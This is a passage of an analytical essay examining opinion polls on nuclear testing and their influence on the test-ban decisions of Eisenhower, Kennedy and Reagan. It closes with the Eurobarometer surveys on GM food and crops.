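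Many people who disliked the tests evidently wanted to keep the weapons. In September 1958, 30% told Gallup they would approve if Britain gave up its hydrogen bombs even if other countries did not, while 57% would disapprove. Rai's *Bruce's Tribe*, a blog post for the pacifist paper *Peace News*, gives the wording and results of later polls, taking those up to 1986 from an academic article on British opinion. In May 1963, 23% wanted to "give up nuclear weapons entirely". That August, only 15% agreed that Britain should have nothing to do with nuclear weapons "under any circumstances". None of these questions is about testing, and a test-ban treaty that let Britain keep its bombs could appeal both to people who wanted to give them up and to people who did not.

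In *Hearts and minds*, a thesis on British nuclear propaganda, Cohen (2019) argues that the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) helped to move the government and the public towards halting atmospheric tests but failed to shake their confidence in the deterrent. The 1958 poll fits well with the claim about the deterrent. The shift against atmospheric tests is harder to credit to CND alone, because opinion was already evenly split over British tests ten months before the campaign's launch in February 1958.

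### Japan after the Lucky Dragon

Fallout from the Bravo test made the crew of the Lucky Dragon ill in March 1954, and the boat's radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in hospital that September. *How Japan Learned About*, an article in the *Asia-Pacific Journal*, cites a poll in which only 2% of the population approved of nuclear testing unconditionally. This is a secondhand report that does not give the pollster, the date or the exact question. The other 98% would include anyone who would accept tests under safeguards or far from Japan, and anyone with no opinion, so the figure does not show that 98% wanted all tests to end.

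In May 1954, housewives in the Suginami district of Tokyo began collecting signatures on a petition to ban hydrogen bombs. The wider campaign gathered more than 30 million signatures, according to the No More Hiroshima & Nagasaki Museum, when Japan had about 90 million people. A petition records only agreement, however, so it is not known how many people refused to sign or signed because they felt pressure from a neighbour.

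Counts of protesters could easily be mistaken for survey results. Hansard (1957) records that in March 1957 the Labour MP Harold Davies put it to Lloyd as a fact that 40% of Japan's people, "or 70 per cent. of the electorate", had protested against the British hydrogen bomb tests. Both percentages correspond to about 36 million people. That is close enough to the number of signatures on the petition to suggest that Davies was counting signatures, and people who signed in 1954 were protesting against hydrogen bombs in general, three years before Britain tested one.

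Without polls that named the countries, it is hard to establish whether the Japanese objected to all tests or mainly to American ones. American records in the nuclear archive of ICAAD, a human rights organisation, contain evidence for both. When the United States planned tests in the Pacific, the newspaper *Mainichi* published an editorial against tests by every country. But at a later meeting of American scientists, Donaldson remarked that French and Russian tests had upset the Japanese less. Root, another scientist there, had been in Japan during a Chinese test and recalled people demonstrating against an American nuclear submarine instead. These are visitors' impressions, and any such difference need not have been political, since an American test had poisoned Japanese fishermen and disrupted the tuna trade.

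### Three American cities, Britain and New Delhi

In September 1961, after the Soviet Union broke the moratorium, Gallup asked the same questions in New York, Chicago, Los Angeles, Britain and New Delhi. One was whether "recent American actions" were in any way to blame for the Russian decision. In the American cities, 5% thought these actions were considerably to blame, compared with 16% in Britain and 26% in New Delhi. The wording cannot explain the differences, unless translation changed it. Even in New Delhi, only a minority chose the answer most critical of the United States.

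Gallup also asked in all three places whether the United States should resume testing or continue its ban. Although the wording was identical, the question meant something slightly different to Americans, who were considering their own country's defence rather than that of an ally or some other country.

The samples differed too. About 18% of Indians lived in towns and cities at the 1961 census, and only about one in 200 lived in Delhi. The national figure is the average of the urban and rural figures, weighted by population. Suppose that 70% of people in New Delhi opposed tests and, generously, that the same share did in every Indian town. National opposition could then be anywhere from 13%, if no villagers opposed tests, to 95%, if all of them did.

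After India resumed nuclear tests in May 1998, *The Times of India* published a telephone poll of about 1,000 people in eight big cities. A deputy editor, Siddharth Varadarajan, admitted to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center that the poll had left out the poor, who made up most of the population.

### Did other publics oppose testing more than Americans did?

The results below come closest to a comparison. The American results are Gallup figures that the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers compiled.

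| Country and date | Whose tests | Question in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, April 1957 | Its own | Approve of Britain's decision to carry out hydrogen bomb tests? | 41% approve, 44% disapprove |
| United States, April 1958 | Its own | Should the US stop testing? | 28% yes, 60% no |
| United States, April 1957 | Everybody's | Should the US agree to stop if all other nations do? | 64% yes, 28% no |
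| Japan, after March 1954 | Not specified | Approve of nuclear testing unconditionally? (secondary report) | 2% approve |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because both concern a country's own tests and neither mentions what other countries would do. Opposition was 16 points higher in Britain, well beyond sampling error. The American poll was taken a year later, but American opposition had been growing since 1955, so a poll there in April 1957 would probably have shown a wider gap. A better reason for caution is that Britain had not yet tested a hydrogen bomb, so the British were judging whether to begin testing them, while Americans were judging whether to give up tests they had been conducting for years. "Disapprove" is also a milder word than "stop", and may have attracted people who just disliked the Conservative government.

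In the same month, 64% of Americans would have joined a general halt to testing, but comparing this figure with Britain's 44% does not show that Americans were keener to end testing.

The closest American equivalent to the 2% of Japanese who approved of testing unconditionally is the 28% of Americans who would not agree to stop even if every other country did. Wording alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Part of it must reflect the fact that the United States had weapons to test, while Japan could expect only fallout from testing. On this evidence, the Japanese, and probably the British, were more hostile to testing than Americans were, but the size of the difference is unknown.

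### The US Information Agency's surveys

The American government could commission its own foreign polls instead of depending on newspapers. President Eisenhower set up the US Information Agency (USIA) in August 1953 "to explain and support U.S. foreign policy", according to *Records of the USIA Part 1* (2021), LexisNexis' guide to the agency's papers. The agency ran libraries and cultural programmes abroad and also commissioned surveys, so it was responsible for both measuring foreign opinion and improving it.

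The agency's regular West European survey, the Barometer, was good by the standards of the time. The Research and Reference Service's *The Current State of Soviet Prestige in Western Europe* (1957) describes the round that followed the Soviet invasion of Hungary in November 1956. Interviewers questioned people aged 21 and over in Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and Austria, chosen by probability sampling rather than by quota. The agency aimed for about 1,200 people in each of the four large countries and 800 in each small one. It advised allowing 4 percentage points either way for the larger samples and 5 for the smaller, more than the 2.8 and 3.5 given by the formula for a simple random sample. The wider margins were sensible because face-to-face surveys usually interview people in clusters, and neighbours tend to resemble one another.

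The same report introduced the split ballot, in which random halves of a sample receive different versions of a question. A split ballot on nuclear tests could have shown directly how much support for a halt depended on mentioning the Russians, but this round asked only about Hungary, the Middle East and the Soviet Union's general reputation. Its results show the same gap between open and closed questions as the American polls on testing. Most people talked about Hungary when asked an open question about what had shaped their impression of Soviet policy, but when asked directly about the Middle East, 82% of the British said Russia wanted to stir up trouble there.

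The agency usually reported a "net favorable" figure, the percentage of favourable answers minus the percentage of unfavourable ones. On that index, British opinion of the hydrogen bomb tests in April 1957 would be 41 − 44 = −3. The index makes trends and countries easy to compare, but it does not show how many people were undecided, since 5% for and 8% against would also give −3. It also has a larger margin of error than either share, about twice as large when few people are undecided and the rest split evenly.

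The USIA's evidence from outside Western Europe was more uneven. The Social Science Japan Data Archive's *Public Opinion Poll on International Issues (FE3-A), 1957* (1998) documents a survey that a Japanese firm, Central Research Services, carried out for the agency in June 1957. The 903 interviews covered subjects including American bases, the security treaty with the United States, the danger of world war and nuclear energy. The archive lists the population behind the sample as "unknown", so it is unclear whether the results represent Japan as a whole. Answers about nuclear energy also do not show what respondents thought of bomb tests.

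American officials had an interest in blurring that distinction, since they hoped enthusiasm for peaceful uses would make the Japanese more tolerant of tests. In the mid-1950s they surveyed visitors before and after a tour of an atomic energy exhibition in Japan co-sponsored by the newspaper *Yomiuri*. The CIA's *SHORIKI, MATSUTARO VOL. 2*, a file on the paper's owner, includes a report that the display was "particularly effective" in overcoming fear of nuclear technology. Students made up 45% of the visitors and industrial workers 6%. The visitors had chosen to spend an hour and a half at the exhibition, so their answers are a poor guide to the views of people who did not attend, and some may have answered out of politeness to their hosts.

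Few people outside the government were supposed to see the Barometer, and the agency marked the 1957 report Confidential. *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Director, Research, Office of Research and Assessment*, which Adler wrote years later, describes rules that let senior members of the relevant congressional committees request confidential polls but not publish them. The polls became public automatically after two years. Practice in the 1950s may have been different. In October 1960, newspapers printed leaked USIA surveys of American prestige, and John F. Kennedy used them in his presidential campaign against Richard Nixon.

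Commercial pollsters also worked abroad. International Research Associates of New York ran "World-Poll" surveys in 1957 and 1958 that covered atomic weapons testing. The file on them in the Churchill Archives Centre's *International Opinion Polling, 1957* (2017) consists largely of press cuttings, which are also secondary reports.

### What officials meant by "world opinion"

Much of what American officials called world opinion did not come from surveys. In early 1955 a working group studied foreign reactions to information about the effects of nuclear weapons, partly by looking at which stories newspapers put first. In Japan, newspapers had led with a fire in Yokohama and talks with the Soviet Union. The group advised that no new statements were needed to counter unfavourable trends. The placement of stories was a reasonable guide to what editors thought would sell, but it did not show whether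 the public was content.

Even when officials cited percentages, the surveys could be very small. One American report in the ICAAD collection states that 75% of people thought the United States led the world in peaceful atomic energy, based on a survey of only 102 people.

Forecasts of opinion were often a diplomat's judgement. In 1958 the American mission to the United Nations predicted that a UN report on radiation would increase opposition to testing, even though the report showed that tests caused only a fraction of the hazard from medical and natural sources. The State Department's *Telegram 1310 From USUN* attributes the expected increase to how the findings would weigh "in public mind". The prediction is plausible because many Americans already feared fallout, but the mission offered it as its own opinion.

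The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* on likely reactions to new American tests describes world opinion as recoiling from nuclear weapons in "an emotional reaction of dismay", which Communist propaganda had cultivated but not created. It also reports that the 1958 suspension brought "universal relief". The polls can neither confirm nor refute that the relief was universal, because the six Barometer countries had roughly 8% of the world's population and no independent pollster could survey the Soviet Union or China, which had nearly a third.

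Foreign leaders also appealed to world opinion. India's government told the United Nations in 1961 that an overwhelming volume of world opinion shared its worry about renewed testing. On 6 September, five days after the Soviet Union resumed testing, Nehru warned Khrushchev about the effect on global opinion, according to the Wilson Center's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961). Nehru had been on record asking for a halt since 1954, but there was no record of what most Indians thought.

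Edward Murrow, the former broadcaster who ran the USIA under Kennedy, reported to the president on foreign reactions to the Soviet decision to resume nuclear testing. A note to *Memorandum From the Director of the United States Information Agency (Murrow)* (Murrow, 1961) quotes his memorandum of 31 August on whether the United States should resume as well, in which he wrote that the real test was of "the will of free men to remain free". This was advice on presenting a policy more than a measurement of opinion.

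When the United States resumed atmospheric tests in April 1962, officials were relieved at how mild the response was. *Memorandum from Battle to Bundy, April 27* gave the White House an assessment that early reactions in Japan were fairly restrained, despite demonstrations, and that Asian leaders rarely held the United States to a harsher standard than the Soviet Union in their criticism. Time's *The Atom* called most of that spring's protests worldwide perfunctory. Both accounts deal mainly with governments, newspapers and crowds. The mild response may mean that people abroad blamed the Soviet Union for ending the moratorium, or only that they had stopped expecting protests to work.

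## What the archives show about polls and presidential decisions

A president's policy can match the polls by coincidence, and the tests of level, movement and order cannot entirely rule that out. Documents can help because some record what a president knew before he decided. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham 1989), the thesis that includes the chapter on the test ban, sets three conditions for saying that opinion influenced a decision. Policy must match opinion, opinion must come first, and papers from the time must show that policymakers knew what the public thought and took it into account. The last condition is the hardest to meet because officials in the 1950s who wrote about "public opinion" could have meant a survey or equally foreign governments, newspapers or crowds.

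From 1945 until Congress cancelled the contract in 1958, the State Department paid NORC for more than 90 confidential surveys of American opinion. Eisenhower therefore had a private source on public opinion during the 1956 campaign, and the department lost it at about the time the testing moratorium began.

### Stevenson, Eisenhower and the confidential polls

Before Stevenson made nuclear testing an election issue, two presidents had rejected proposals to halt it. In 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, wanted Truman to postpone the first hydrogen bomb test and offer the Soviet Union a ban on such explosions. Truman briefly considered the idea but went ahead because the weather would have stretched a short delay to six months. In February 1954 Thomas Murray of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which developed and tested American bombs, suggested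 a moratorium to draw the Soviets into disarmament talks. Eisenhower refused and approved the Bravo test. In response to the alarm that followed, he promised not to build bigger hydrogen bombs and, a year later, supported scientific studies of fallout. But he was still just as opposed to a test ban after a review in June 1954.

Graham argues that Eisenhower won the 1956 argument over a test ban because he understood public opinion and Stevenson did not. Eisenhower had access to the State Department's polling on the issue. In September and October he attacked Stevenson's proposal as unilateral and insisted on strict verification. Judging by the polls, these appear to have been the proposal's weakest points. Stevenson consulted no surveys and judged the public mood from his mail, the enthusiasm of his crowds and the advice of scientists who already agreed with him.

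The story is plausible, but access to a poll doesn't prove that Eisenhower used it. He hardly needed NORC's polls to know that, as a retired general, he would win an argument about trusting the Russians, and he had opposed a halt for two years before Stevenson proposed one. The issue also may not have moved many votes. *The American Voter* (1960), the standard study of the elections of the 1950s, concluded that Stevenson's foreign policy made almost no impression on voters. Graham fairly objects that the study's survey never asked about the test ban and relied on open questions, which tend to produce low figures for any single issue. He thinks that voters heard Stevenson's message and rejected it. Still, only a few per cent named testing as an important election issue without prompting, so it probably did little more than confirm a choice that most of Eisenhower's supporters had already made.

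Whether policy matched majority opinion depends on the poll question. More than 80% of Americans wanted U.S. tests to continue, and the tests continued. About 65% would also have accepted a joint ban, but the administration was not willing to negotiate one separately from other arms control measures. When the Soviet Union offered a joint moratorium, the administration tied any test ban to an end to the production of bomb material, of which the United States already had far more. Policy did not change, so there is no way to test whether it moved with opinion or which moved first.

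Graham also believes that Stevenson delayed a test ban, because his campaign cut short work on a joint ban begun inside the administration in mid-September. If so, the delay was brief. By May 1957 Eisenhower had told his disarmament adviser, Harold Stassen, to seek European support for a moratorium. A month later he was inclined to accept a Soviet offer of a two- or three-year halt, until AEC scientists persuaded him that they needed more tests to develop better tactical weapons and a bomb with less fallout.

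### Why Eisenhower stopped testing

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. Establishing the moratorium took seven months and "many hurried tests", according to *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA. Eisenhower at first refused. *The First Debate Over Downwinders*, a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, reports that the scientists advising him, led by George Kistiakowsky and Herbert York, wanted to accept. He sided with the Pentagon, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the AEC, but by late August he had overruled the Pentagon and the AEC.

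Foreign opinion is the best documented reason for the change. In February, an unsigned *Memorandum to the President* (1958) complained that many people saw an end to testing as "forced from a reluctant United States by the pressure of righteous world opinion". The writer wanted to resist that pressure by explaining the value of more tests. By the summer Eisenhower expected to give in. On 10 July he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, discussed the growing pressure "from the point of view of foreign relations" (Greene, *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles*, 1958). Eisenhower was ready to tell the AEC to add any tests it really needed to the current series, because he would probably have to make a political decision soon.

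Dulles was more emphatic later that summer. *Memorandum of Conversation*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, records his warning that unless the United States took "a radical step now" it would in effect choose to "go it alone" as a militaristic nation without friends or allies. In August he revised the draft announcement of the suspension. In *Telegram Secto 8 From John Foster Dulles at USUN*, he thought the announcement could allow peaceful nuclear explosions "without loss of world propaganda effect", since the Soviet declaration of March had done much the same.

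Much of this was competition with the Soviet Union for the approval of other countries. In April Eisenhower liked his press secretary James Hagerty's idea for a United Nations conference on banning tests because it might "make Khrushchev squirm", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. In a memo in the ICAAD collection, Dulles recommended announcing that the United States was ready for an inspected suspension, to regain the initiative before a summit meeting. The memo also shows that Dulles had more in mind than the wishes of allied governments. He thought Britain's attitude would depend heavily on whether Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act, which restricted the sharing of nuclear secrets. The British government eventually opposed the suspension.

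Eisenhower also mentioned American opinion as one of the pressures on him, and Graham reports that the administration's own polls showed most people favoured a ban if the Soviet Union joined it. Letters to the White House supported a ban, while newspaper columnists, who had previously opposed one, were now divided. Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, and Edward Teller, the physicist who had championed the hydrogen bomb, wanted to continue testing. In a message of July 1958, they feared that public opinion would force the country to stop altogether. To prevent this, they proposed either limiting each side's fallout or banning tests that spread fallout beyond the test site, while still allowing everyone to test underground. The official who summarised their message, in a memo among the Office of the Historian's records, thought the limit on fallout would ease worries about health but would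 not be enough politically. The Partial Test Ban Treaty later adopted something close to their second proposal.

Historians of the protest movement take such fears more seriously than Graham does. Robert Divine's *Blowing on the Wind* (1978) begins the history of the test ban with the public controversy over fallout. Lawrence Wittner's *Resisting the Bomb* (1997) argues that protest at home and abroad pushed governments into restraint they would not otherwise have chosen. It quotes Eisenhower's 1958 remark that world opinion was more powerful than thermonuclear weapons in obliging the United States to follow certain policies. The American movement was also organised by then. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), founded in 1957, had 150 chapters across the country, according to Arms Control Wonk.

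Graham objects that fewer than one American in ten has ever joined a mass demonstration, and that most of the public supported a joint ban before the protest groups took up fallout. This is a good argument that protesters did not create the majority, but it does not show that they had no influence, because a president may not worry about a majority that nobody hears from. Jeffrey Knopf's *Domestic politics, citizen activism, and U.S. nuclear arms control policy* studies protest under Eisenhower, Kennedy and Reagan, identifies four ways in which citizens' movements can affect arms control, and treats activism and wider public opinion as interacting forces. On that account, SANE could have had influence in 1958 without changing many people's opinions.

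Technical changes made a halt to testing easier to accept. According to an assessment in the Office of the Historian's records, American heavy warheads would be close to their maximum performance after the 1958 series, although lighter ones, such as those for the Polaris submarine missile, might need more tests. The United States had also shown in 1957 that it could test underground. That ability does little to explain the 1958 moratorium, which covered underground tests as well, but it helps explain why a partial ban was acceptable five years later.

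The scientists' report on detection mattered mainly for the timing. In the spring, a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe told Eisenhower that secret underground tests could be detected, which led to the Geneva meeting of American and Soviet experts. The government planned to announce the suspension when the experts' report came out, but they were still meeting on 10 July, when Eisenhower was already preparing for a decision. Their findings were also less secure than they looked, because Bethe's panel had relied on data from one test series. Strauss (1958), in *Memorandum for the Files of Lewis L. Strauss*, records a visit that December from Teller, who insisted that the scientists had been wrong about detection and expected the Geneva talks to end in a harmful treaty.

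Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman and a determined opponent of a ban, had left in the middle of the year. The AEC lost an influential voice, but its position did not change because his successor, John McCone, also opposed a ban. Foreign pressure was probably Eisenhower's main reason for stopping tests, and the Geneva report gave him an occasion to do so. American opinion seems to have mattered less, though he might have hesitated if his polls had shown that most people opposed a joint halt.

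### Was the suspension unpopular?

Graham makes two doubtful claims: that Eisenhower suspended nuclear tests against the wishes of the majority, and that the lack of public support later helped end the moratorium.

Graham's statement that most Americans disapproved of Eisenhower's testing moratorium depends on treating it as a unilateral halt, like the one that 60% of Americans rejected in April 1958. Eisenhower offered to stop for as long as the Soviet Union did. Gallup's January 1958 question, about a ban "if Russia also agrees", was much closer to those terms. Graham counts that question among those on a joint ban, and writes that when pollsters asked about one, people "consistently approved". He also writes that the public "only weakly supported" a fairly short moratorium, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that most Americans disapproved.

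Polls taken during the halt also suggest that people accepted it. In November 1959 Gallup asked about extending the agreement, which was the kind of joint halt that Graham says won approval in polls. In the Minnesota Poll of March 1960, when Russia was also observing the halt, more people opposed resuming tests than favoured it.

The sequence of events weakens the second claim. Two conservative magazines, *Fortune* and *U.S. News & World Report*, criticised the moratorium in mid-1959. Nelson Rockefeller, a Republican contender for president, then called for underground tests, with support from former President Truman and Senator Henry Jackson, both Democrats. At the end of the year, after bitter exchanges between Soviet and American scientists, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. These events came before the Minnesota poll that found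 most people still against new tests. The first poll in Graham's collection to show a majority for resuming tests dates from January 1961, after Eisenhower had advised Kennedy to resume them. The polls suggest that politicians and editors turned against the moratorium first and the public followed about a year later, as Zaller's theory would predict. The evidence is thin because the polls covered only one state and their wording changed.

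### Kennedy and the return to testing

Kennedy favoured a test ban when he took office and did not want to resume testing, although he approved preparations for it. By June 1961 a majority in Gallup's national poll wanted new tests. Kennedy did not resume testing until after the Soviet Union broke the moratorium, so for at least part of that summer his policy did not match majority opinion. His approval rating, which averaged about 75% during the period, allowed him to do this.

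Graham says that after the Soviet announcement public opinion became virtually unanimous and Kennedy had no choice. But the figure behind that claim, 89% in Minnesota, comes from a poll in which people were told that the United States had already begun testing again and then asked whether they approved. The poll measured the public's reaction to the decision, so the result cannot have caused it. Gallup's special survey that month covered only three American cities, so it cannot show that the whole country was nearly unanimous. Kennedy had a simpler reason to resume, because the American promise to stop depended on the Soviet Union keeping its own, which it had broken. The Soviet Union went on to explode about 50 bombs in the atmosphere in 60 days. Before resuming, the United States proposed a ban on atmospheric tests, which the Soviets rejected. Graham regards this offer as a gesture to public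 opinion.

The decision to test in the atmosphere comes closest to meeting the standard of movement. Kennedy announced preparations for such tests on 2 November 1961, before the public supported them. Opinion shifted in favor that winter, by more than sampling error can explain, and Kennedy made his final decision on 2 March 1962.

The Soviet tests probably changed minds in the White House as well as among the public, and the weapons laboratories, the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs were all pressing Kennedy to go ahead with testing. Public opinion was therefore not necessarily the cause of his decision. Graham describes it as reinforcing their campaign, which seems about right and is a smaller role than leaving Kennedy no choice.

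### The treaty of 1963

In 1962 the United States put forward a detailed draft of a partial test ban, close to the treaty it signed a year later. By Graham's account, Kennedy settled on this limited aim without knowing that the public strongly supported a joint ban. Neither his pollster, Louis Harris, nor his national security staff had noticed that people distinguished between stopping tests alone and stopping them jointly with the Soviet Union. Kennedy learned of the support only after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, from how crowds responded to his speeches.

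The evidence for this is weaker than for most of Graham's history. It comes from two 1989 interviews with Carl Kaysen, a former member of Kennedy's staff, more than 25 years after the events. Graham himself advises scholars to establish influence from primary documents, not mainly from interviews with participants. Graham also says polls came too late to affect the negotiations, because Harris and the commercial pollsters began reporting support for a joint ban only after the negotiators had initialled the treaty in late July 1963. That dating is doubtful, since Harris had reported 73% support in a newspaper on 8 July, before the Moscow talks opened. The best-known cheers for the treaty came even later, at Billings, Montana, the day after the Senate vote.

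Graham thinks ignorance of the polls may have prevented a comprehensive ban, which would have covered underground tests too. Some of Kennedy's advisers recalled that he regretted not negotiating one. But it is far from clear that better polling would have been enough. In May 1963, a private count of senators put a comprehensive treaty ten votes short of ratification, and the Soviet Union was refusing the inspections the United States wanted. A ban that excluded underground tests avoided that dispute.

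Soviet interests also help explain the treaty's timing. Moscow had resisted exempting underground tests partly because it thought the United States and Britain would have a technical advantage there, according to a Hoover Institution history of arms control. Arms Control Wonk suggests that Khrushchev became willing to accept a partial ban once Soviet scientists could improve their weapons underground. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, public opinion alone probably would not have produced the treaty, despite worldwide fear of fallout. The essay attributes the treaty to the shock of the Cuban missile crisis and Khrushchev's desperate need to reduce tension and the cost of the arms race.

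The missile crisis is a strong candidate for explaining the treaty's timing. Graham agrees that it gave the negotiations their final push, but finds little sign that it changed what Americans thought about a test ban. If most of them had favoured a joint ban since 1955, their support cannot explain why governments agreed to one in 1963 rather than in 1958 or 1960. The protest movement is a more plausible cause of the timing than the polls, because it grew during those years. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later gave SANE, Women Strike for Peace and the chemist Linus Pauling much of the credit for moving Kennedy towards a treaty. But the movement opposed all tests, so it would not have chosen a treaty that allowed hundreds more underground.

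Public opinion probably mattered most in the Senate. The Cambridge thesis *John F. Kennedy and the Summer of Peace, 1963* reports that Kennedy was pessimistic that summer and told aides that getting the treaty through would be "almost in the nature of a miracle". Twenty-three senators had consistently voted against him on related issues. In a full Senate, 34 votes would have blocked ratification, so opponents needed only 11 more. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 to 19, so at least four of the 23 did not vote against it.

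Graham attributes this to polls published after the negotiators had agreed on the text. Once senators saw how popular the treaty was, they had nothing to gain from a long fight. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since the polls came out before the vote on 24 September. But the administration was also bargaining for support. It promised the Joint Chiefs more underground tests and the ability to resume atmospheric ones quickly, and it won over Eisenhower. It also kept Stevenson away from the signing ceremony in Moscow and invited senators instead. These steps gave cautious senators other reasons to vote yes, and the vote alone cannot show which reasons mattered most.

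### Graham's thresholds

From this history and three other cases Graham derives a scale that links the level of support to its effect on policy.

| Public support | Label | Claimed effect on policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Plurality | Rarely influences decisions | The SALT II treaty of 1979 |
| 50% to 59% | Majority | A popular president can defy it, but gives opponents an opening | The moratorium of 1958 |
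| 60% to 69% | Consensus | Influences policy even against powerful agencies | The start of test ban talks |
| 70% to 79% | Preponderance | Makes the system act and deters opponents | The 1963 treaty |
| 80% and above | Virtual unanimity | Sweeps opposition away | The resumption of tests in 1961 |

The other cases are the failed plan to put atomic energy under international control after 1945, the SALT I agreements of 1972, which included limits on missile defences, and SALT II, which limited long-range nuclear weapons but which the Senate never ratified. Graham set the boundary for a consensus near two-thirds because that is the share of the Senate needed to ratify a treaty. The effects in the table come from the four cases, so the scale's fit to them is unsurprising and gives little evidence of how well it would fit others.

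Graham's scale does not fit the test ban decisions especially well. Support for a joint ban was already at the consensus level in March 1955, but the administration did not begin to change its position until 1957. Support averaged between 67% and 73% over the whole period, depending on which questions one includes, but the comprehensive ban that many of those questions described never came. Graham answers that support also needs leaders who know about it and advocates who can appeal to it. This is sensible, but it makes the scale hard to refute, because one can always blame the failure of a popular policy on politicians who misread the public.

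A single poll can also fall into several bands on Graham's scale, depending on whose answers are counted. In Gallup's poll of August 1963, support for the treaty was a plurality among all adults (49%), a consensus among those who had heard of it (63%) and a preponderance among those who had heard of it and held a view (79%). On Graham's scale, these bands imply very different prospects in the Senate.

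Whether a poll asks a general or a specific question can matter even more. During the SALT II debate, about 70% of Americans favoured arms control talks with the Soviet Union, while support for the treaty itself peaked at around 40% and then fell. NBC and the Associated Press asked both kinds of question in the same surveys, so differences between surveys don't explain the gap. The lower figure was the better guide to the treaty's fate, although the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan would have made ratification very difficult at any level of support.

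Gilens and Page's study of proposed policy changes found that the government adopted about 43% of the changes that 80% of the public favoured, and about 30% of those favoured by a narrow majority. Larger majorities succeeded more often, as Graham would expect, but there is no sign that opposition collapses at 80%. Most of those proposals never reached the stage of a signed treaty awaiting a vote, when public support may count for more.

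### A halt that Reagan refused

In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing again and invited the United States to join it. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Back Atom Test Ban* reported a Gallup poll of 11 to 14 April 1986 in which 56% of Americans wanted to join the Soviet moratorium, 35% did not and 9% were undecided. Reagan maintained that underground tests were vital to national security and continued them.

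The public faced a choice similar to the one in 1958, with the other side having already stopped testing. People again worried about falling behind. Of those polled, 47% thought a loss of American nuclear strength was the greater risk of war, while 39% were more afraid of the arms race. The first group was more reluctant to stop testing.

Reagan's refusal is consistent with Graham's scale, on which a popular president can defy a majority below 60%. His approval rating was above 60% that spring. His opponents also gained an opening, as the scale predicts. In August the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for a year for all but the smallest tests. It gave way in October, just before Reagan met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Reykjavik.

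But the Reagan case shows that majority support for a joint halt to testing does not always produce one. In 1957, 64% of Americans wanted to stop if every other country did. Support was only eight points lower in 1986, and differences in wording could account for some of that gap. By 1958, Eisenhower had come to want a test ban, and Dulles was warning him that the country would lose its friends without one. Reagan did not want a ban, and underground tests spread too little fallout to cause the same alarm abroad. The Soviet Union waited 18 months for the United States to join its moratorium, then resumed testing in February 1987.

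## The Eurobarometer surveys on biotechnology, 1996 to 2002

The polling record on GM food and crops in Europe is much better than the American record on nuclear tests, because American pollsters seldom repeated the wording of their questions, while the European Commission put much the same questions to people in all fifteen member states three times in six years. The interviews took place in October and November 1996 (CORDIS, *Europeans and modern biotechnology*), from 1 November to 15 December 1999 (European Commission, *The Europeans and biotechnology*, 2000), and in September and October 2002 (GESIS, *Eurobarometer 58.0*). The moratorium on new GM crops began between the 1996 and 1999 rounds and was still in force in 2002.

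### Four questions about each use

George Gaskell, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, led the international team that analysed the surveys. His *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (2000) describes the 1999 round. Interviewers questioned 16,082 people aged 15 and over, about 1,000 in each country, chosen by multistage random sampling. The 2002 round had about 16,500 respondents. The margin of error is about 1 percentage point for the whole EU and about 3 for a single country.

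The interviewer read out a one-sentence description of each use of biotechnology and asked whether it was useful, whether it was risky, whether it was morally acceptable and whether it should be encouraged. People could definitely agree (scored +2), tend to agree (+1), tend to disagree (−1) or definitely disagree (−2). In 1999 they judged seven uses, including genetic tests for inherited diseases, medicines made by bacteria carrying human genes, and the cloning of animals.

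The questionnaire described GM food as "using modern biotechnology in the production of foods", for example to give them more protein, a longer shelf life or a different taste, and did not mention genes. It described GM crops as "transferring genes from plant species into crop plants" to make them resist insects. The insect-resistant maize that the EU had already approved carries a gene from a soil bacterium, so respondents were judging a milder change than the one on the market.

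In 1999 Europeans were about neutral on GM crops and clearly against GM food, but differences between the survey questions make this gap hard to explain. Gaskell attributes it to BSE ("mad cow disease") and other food scares, and to the lack of labels, which left shoppers unable to avoid GM ingredients. He infers that the public worried less about the environmental dangers campaigners stressed than about food safety. That may be right, but people may also have been reacting to the examples in the questions, since the crop question offered a more practical benefit than the change of taste mentioned in the food question.

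Only four uses of biotechnology appeared in both the 1996 and 1999 surveys: genetic testing, medicines, crops and food. Gaskell treats the questions about them as trend questions, but the other questions had changed. In 1999 the team also asked about cloning animals, two years after newspapers had responded to Dolly the sheep with talk of cloned humans, and this may have affected people's answers about the other uses. The list changed again in 2002, when the team asked about enzymes for washing powder and about growing organs in animals for transplant.

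### From four answers to "support"

Four yes-or-no answers can combine in sixteen ways, but Gaskell found that only three combinations were common across all the uses. "Supporters" thought a use was useful, not risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. "Risk-tolerant supporters" agreed, except that they saw a risk. "Opponents" thought it useless, risky, morally unacceptable and not worth encouraging. Gaskell calls these three groups together the "decided public" and calculates support and opposition as shares of that public alone. This leaves out people who skipped a question and people who answered all four in an unusual combination, such as someone who considered GM food useful and acceptable but did not want to encourage it.

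Gaskell also gives each group as a share of everyone interviewed, so readers can see how the exclusion affects the figures. In the table, "support" combines supporters and risk-tolerant supporters. Some rows add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

| Use | Year | Support, of the decided | Opposition, of the decided | Support, of everyone | Opposition, of everyone | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
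| GM food | 1996 | 61% | 39% | 32% | 20% | 48% |
| GM food | 1999 | 47% | 53% | 21% | 24% | 55% |
| GM crops | 1996 | 79% | 21% | 46% | 12% | 42% |
| GM crops | 1999 | 67% | 34% | 30% | 15% | 55% |
| Medicines | 1996 | 91% | 9% | 59% | 6% | 35% |
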